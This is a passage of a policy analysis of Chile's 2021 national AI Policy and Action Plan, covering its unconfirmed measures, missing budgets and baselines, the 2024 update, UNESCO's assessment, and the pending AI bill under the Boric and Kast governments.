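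Labbé's remedies only loosely address the problem. Digital education might help people resist manipulation, but wider internet access could expose more of them to it. The statement she wants was also partly in place already, through an October 2021 constitutional amendment that she does not discuss. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to serve people, and it protects brain activity and the information drawn from it.

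But her concern does point to a gap in the Policy. The consumer chapter describes companies using AI to predict people's tastes and personalise offers, and its remedies are information and rules against discrimination. It does not address the risk that a company might use the same predictions to exploit someone's weaknesses.

### The AI bill

A bill now in Congress would ban AI systems that manipulate behaviour in harmful ways. Deputies filed a first AI bill in 2023, and Gabriel Boric's government added its own, Boletín 16821-19, in May 2024. Aisén Etcheverry, the science minister at the time, had sat on the Policy's expert committee. Congress merged the two bills, and the Chamber of Deputies passed the merged bill and sent it to the Senate.

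The bill follows the European Union's AI Act in imposing more duties on systems that can do more harm. It has four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*. It would ban harmful manipulation, social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric recognition in public places. Systems used in education, employment, health and public order would face strict limits. A supervisory body could audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM (an inflation-linked tax unit), or roughly 1.4 billion pesos.

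This would put into law much of what the Action Plan left to a working group and a list of recommendations. The benefit-ranking system would probably count as high-risk, as it does under the European law, and the agency would then have enforceable duties.

The bill may change completely before it passes, because President José Antonio Kast's government announced in August 2026 that it would replace the whole text. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the Boric version "incongruent" and looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which she saw as encouraging investment and innovation, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). Her argument is close to the one MinCiencia made in 2021, and it has met a similar objection. *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that experts warned the government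 would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

In July 2026 the Chamber of Deputies approved in general, with 128 votes in favour, a narrower bill against deepfakes that recognises a "right to digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and content creators, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

The Senate's committee on future challenges waited for the government's replacement text, which did not arrive. In November the committee unanimously approved the existing bill in general, which cleared it for a vote by the full Senate, CNN Chile reported. The provisional deadline for amendments was 4 December, and senators expected the ministry's text by then. The bill will have to go back to the Chamber of Deputies if the Senate changes it.

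## The Action Plan: commitments, targets and results

Initiative 67, which is to set goals for Chilean AI research up to 2030, is a typical entry in the Action Plan. MinCiencia is responsible for it, its status is "recommendation" and its start year is 2022. The entry has no budget, no deadline for setting the goals and no indicator for judging the result.

The other entries follow the same format. According to the text in the Diario Oficial, the plan includes deadlines over the coming decade, but the plan gives start years instead. A few descriptions contain something measurable, such as 1,200 new public Wi-Fi points, or faster connections in nearly 10,000 schools by the end of 2029. Both belong to telecommunications programmes that began in 2020.

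The start years are not very informative either. Although the plan was meant to cover ten years, every measure starts by 2022. Initiative 39, a recommendation to guarantee scientists access to future networks, has a start year of 2020, before the plan existed. Some entries are also vague about who is responsible. Two list "technology industries" and another lists technology trade associations, so no particular organisation is accountable for the work.

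### How many measures had a commitment

At the launch, Couve presented 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives, as Radio Antillanca reported. The Ministerio de Ciencia document numbers 184, including the duplicate entry on doctoral students. A count of the labels gives these totals:

| Axis | Recommendation | Confirmed | In progress | Completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors | 39 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 65 |
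| Development and adoption | 32 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 48 |
| Ethics, regulation and impacts | 38 | 31 | 2 | 0 | 71 |
| **Total** | **109** | **36** | **37** | **2** | **184** |

Proposals that no responsible body had accepted made up 59% of the plan. The Policy added less than the other 75 measures suggest, although that number looks like a reasonable start for a country's first AI policy. Of the 36 confirmed measures, 19 concern intellectual property and culture. Another 13 measures, 12 of them in progress and one completed, had started in 2019 or 2020. Without these two groups, 43 measures remain, less than a quarter of the plan. They include the 5G and fibre tenders, which the telecommunications authority would very probably have run anyway.

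The first axis, which covers talent, infrastructure and data, has no confirmed measures. Public bodies were either already doing the work or had not agreed to do it. The third axis has the most confirmed measures, but outside intellectual property and culture only 12 of its 52 measures were confirmed.

Their timing further weakened the recommendations. About three-quarters of them had a start year of 2022, and Piñera left office that March, so his government was proposing work that Gabriel Boric's ministers would have to accept, fund and carry out. MinCiencia did, however, openly label the measures that lacked a commitment.

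### Money

The plan gives no cost for any measure and no total, and the Policy had no fund of its own. Separate budgets, each with its own purpose, funded some of the work. The state was subsidising the fibre network, Corfo was funding its own programmes, and the Inter-American Development Bank was supporting the training of officials, the work on ethical algorithms and the system for retraining workers.

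The Ministry of Finance, which controls the budget, appears as a responsible body in seven entries, including tax benefits for companies that share data, performance targets for agencies and new purchasing rules. All seven are recommendations, so the ministry had not confirmed any task in the plan.

The consequences were most serious for research. The Policy aimed to bring Chilean AI research up to the OECD average, which would take a lot of money, but the initiative to increase AI research funding was a recommendation, as were the postdoctoral posts and the proposed Millennium Institute.

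Funding was still a problem years later. The Boric government's AI bill originally included one new post, a head of department in MinCiencia. According to *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, MinCiencia's handover report to the next government, the finance committee of the Chamber of Deputies objected to the bill's funding and to the post. The government removed the post from the bill, partly to save money.

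### The OECD average as a target

Most of the Policy's targets compare Chile with the OECD average. Chile was to equal or exceed it in six areas:

- the number of AI experts with a master's degree or doctorate
- AI research and development
- investment in AI start-ups that grow out of scientific research
- economic growth due to AI
- women's participation in AI research
- women's participation in the AI industry

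The Policy aimed to exceed the average on "various" indicators in the medium term and to move towards leading Latin America in AI within the decade.

The OECD average is a demanding standard for Chile. A footnote to the research target in the Ministerio de Ciencia's 2024 update puts the OECD average in 2020 at 2.74 and Chile at 0.33. The footnote gives no unit, but the figures are apparently spending on research and development as a percentage of GDP. To reach 2.74 by 2031, Chile would have had to raise its percentage by about a fifth every year for 11 years, but private research spending had not been growing.

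Those figures cover research in every field. Chile could in principle reach the average in AI alone by concentrating its spending there, but the Policy does not specify whether success would be measured by funding, researchers, publications or citations. The average also moves, so Chile could double its AI research and still fall further behind if richer countries invest faster.

The growth target is even harder to check. The Policy cites an Inter-American Development Bank estimate that AI could add one percentage point to Chile's growth for every three points up to 2035. National accounts record total growth and do not separate the part due to AI. An economist would have to estimate how Chile would have grown without AI and do the same for the other OECD countries.

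Leading Latin America was a much easier target to reach, because Chile already ranked second there in the 2020 readiness index that the Policy cites. But a country can lead the region and still be far below the OECD average, so reaching this target would be weak evidence that Chile had met the other six.

### Measuring progress without a baseline

MinCiencia needed a baseline to measure progress towards any of these targets. According to the text in the Diario Oficial, Chile had no suitable indicators of AI research and technology transfer, and no official, reliable measure of AI's effect on productivity. The only source on the state's own use of AI was a survey by the government's digital division.

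For companies and the state, the Action Plan relied on improving existing surveys and on the proposed census of AI systems. For research, initiatives 66 to 68 made MinCiencia solely responsible for choosing indicators and establishing a baseline, setting the goals for 2030, and then monitoring the results. All three initiatives were only recommendations, so the ministry had written targets for AI research without confirming that it would work out how to measure them.

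The targets for women had the same problem, since the measures to establish how many women worked in AI research and the AI industry were also recommendations. The heading above the research indicators mistakenly repeats one from the infrastructure chapter about speeding up the national connectivity system.

MinCiencia's action plan for general science policy in 2023–2026 is more precise than the 2021 AI plan. By the ministry's account, it identifies responsible institutions, deadlines, targets and indicators. It was easier to make precise because it came later, covers only four years and deals mostly with work closer to the ministry's own responsibilities. But nothing about AI prevented MinCiencia from giving at least an expected completion date for each confirmed measure in the 2021 plan.

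### What the Boric government found

The handover report is the closest thing to an official account of the Policy's results. It describes the 2021 Policy as a valuable strategic base but says the state lacked the means to carry it out in 2022. Monitoring of the Action Plan was at an early stage, with no established system for reporting progress or setting priorities. The network of contacts in other ministries was small, informal and vulnerable to staff turnover. Public bodies had principles for using AI but no common guidance on assessing risks or buying systems.

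MinCiencia had an interest in this account, because a weak starting point makes the following four years look better. But the report agrees with the Policy's 2021 text on the main point, that there was no national baseline and ministers were making decisions with fragmentary information.

The Boric government added some of the coordination and monitoring that had been missing. By 2025, the network had grown to 18 ministries and agencies that reported regularly on their measures, and a council of ministers for AI had met for the first time. MinCiencia also issued guidance on using AI in public bodies and set up a website to report on the plan's progress. These changes made it easier to check whether agencies were keeping their commitments. However, the handover report does not give the number of measures completed under either the 2021 plan or its successor.

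### UNESCO's assessment

In 2023 Chile carried out UNESCO's AI readiness assessment, which examines a country's laws, institutions, data, education and infrastructure to see how well the country could develop and use AI ethically. The assessment combines statistics with discussion, and more than 300 people in Chile took part through six regional meetings and one national online meeting. Chile was the first Latin American country to complete it.

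Some of the assessment's results were encouraging. Chile had 133 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people, and 98% of the population had access to at least a 3G network. When UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, visited Santiago in May 2024, she said Chile had accepted recommendations on protecting personal data and strengthening existing law, involving a wider range of people, especially women, in designing algorithms, and investing in fast internet and cybersecurity. She called Chile a world reference for ethical progress in AI, according to Semanario Local, which carried the government's announcement.

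Azoulay's praise should not count for much, because UNESCO was a partner as well as an assessor. It had convened a regional summit on AI ethics with the Chilean government in October 2023, and it wanted other countries to adopt its method. The assessment itself is more useful. MinCiencia describes it as the first structured diagnosis of the country's readiness, so later governments can use it to measure change from 2023. It cannot show what the Policy achieved in its first two years, because nobody had made a comparable assessment in 2021.

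### What the rankings measure

The rankings are better known than the UNESCO assessment but less informative about the Policy. Chile ranked 47th in 2020 in the index of governments' readiness for AI by the consultancy Oxford Insights and a Canadian research centre, but this was before the Policy and is at most a starting point. Chile ranked first in the Latin American AI Index in 2023, and both the update and the handover report present this as a result of the Policy.

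There are good reasons to doubt that the Policy explains much of Chile's ranking. Chile's networks and universities were already strong by regional standards in 2021, and the index measures their level, which took decades to build. The index also compares countries, so Chile can rise because a neighbour has done badly. One part of the index covers national vision and institutions, and the update reports that Chile gets credit there for adopting the Policy with wide public participation. A country can therefore score higher on that part for having a policy, whether or not anyone carries it out.

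The handover report is inconsistent about the Policy's effect. Its chapter on the AI bill says that Chile became a regional leader thanks to the 2021 Policy. Its chapter on the Policy says that such rankings could not show how ready the state was, and that "perceptions of leadership" should not be confused with actual capacity. The second view is better supported. To show the Policy's effect, an evaluator would need to compare Chile's progress before and after 2021 with that of similar countries, or trace particular results to particular measures. The doctoral grants reserved for AI are one case where such a link is plausible.

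### Why the government updated the Policy

The Boric government began revising the Policy in 2023, less than two years after its launch. It did so mainly because generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, had spread quickly since 2022. The handover report mentions sexualised images of children, disinformation and impersonation among the new problems. The government also wanted the Policy to work alongside the AI bill it was preparing.

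MinCiencia combined the UNESCO meetings, advice from experts and the Senate, and an online consultation on the third axis. The consultation drew 640 people, three times as many as in 2021. Between 78% and 92% agreed with the proposals, about the same as in the first consultation.

The update keeps the 2031 end date, the three axes and most of the content of the first two. Its general objective changes from placing Chile at the forefront of AI to promoting ethical and responsible AI that supports a new model of development. Three principles replace the original four. They add accountability and call for systems that people can properly control and oversee. They also call for developers to minimise unforeseen as well as foreseen harm, which is closer to safety in the technical sense than anything in the 2021 text.

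The third axis changed most. MinCiencia renamed it "governance and ethics" and expanded it from six chapters to ten. The government's announcement presented five of these as new (international cooperation, the environment, inclusion, children, and culture), but the 2021 documents had already covered most of these topics. For example, climate was an objective in the second axis, and culture had ten initiatives. Consumer protection had a chapter in 2021 but has none in the update.

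The update made the targets more modest. It keeps the OECD average as the goal for research and for women's participation in research, but no longer for experts, start-up investment, growth or women in industry. It also omits the aim of leading Latin America. These changes make the Policy more realistic but leave even fewer ways to judge whether it has worked.

### The new action plan

The April 2024 decree updating the policy said that a new action plan would follow. Aisén Etcheverry, the science minister, presented it in May with 177 measures, slightly fewer than in 2021. The measures had half-yearly deadlines, and 100 were due by 2026. The ministries responsible had agreed to complete these 100 during Boric's term, according to Semanario Local.

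The new plan was a clear improvement on the 2021 plan, which had 75 measures that were confirmed, in progress or completed, and no column for deadlines. The new one had at least 100 measures with both an agreed body and a date. However, Boric's term ended in March 2026, so a measure due in the first half of that year could still be on time in June, after he had left office.

The examples in Marca Chile (2024), the English version of the announcement, include a register of the country's AI infrastructure. The 2021 plan had already recommended starting one in 2022, so the register had probably made little progress since then. Other examples were newer, such as ethical standards for publishing health databases and policies to protect children.

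At the launch, Etcheverry said that 24% of microbusinesses, 30% of small and medium-sized firms and 35% of large firms were adopting AI. According to the decree signed the month before, adoption was low and trustworthy data on it were scarce. Both statements could be true if the survey behind the minister's figures counted even slight use of an AI tool, but the announcement gives no source.

### Under the Kast government

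The update is a supreme decree, so it stayed in force when José Antonio Kast took office in March 2026, and the Policy still formally runs until 2031. Work on the measures could still stop, because the decree does not oblige ministers to fund them or meet the deadlines their predecessors accepted. The 77 measures outside the group of 100 were presumably due later, which leaves most of them to the new government.

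The outgoing MinCiencia recommended a revised action plan for 2026–2028, with better measures of readiness and regular monitoring of new risks. It also advised giving the network of ministry contacts a formal basis so that it could survive changes of government. In the same report, MinCiencia calls the network a permanent mechanism, but the network still lacked formal status in March 2026, so new ministers could easily neglect it.

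Kast's government does not appear to have said whether it will adopt the revised plan, keep the existing one or write a new policy. Its decision to replace the text of the AI bill suggests it wants lighter regulation, which would affect the third axis most. It would have less reason to drop the measures on talent, infrastructure and business, because its science minister also wants AI to attract investment.
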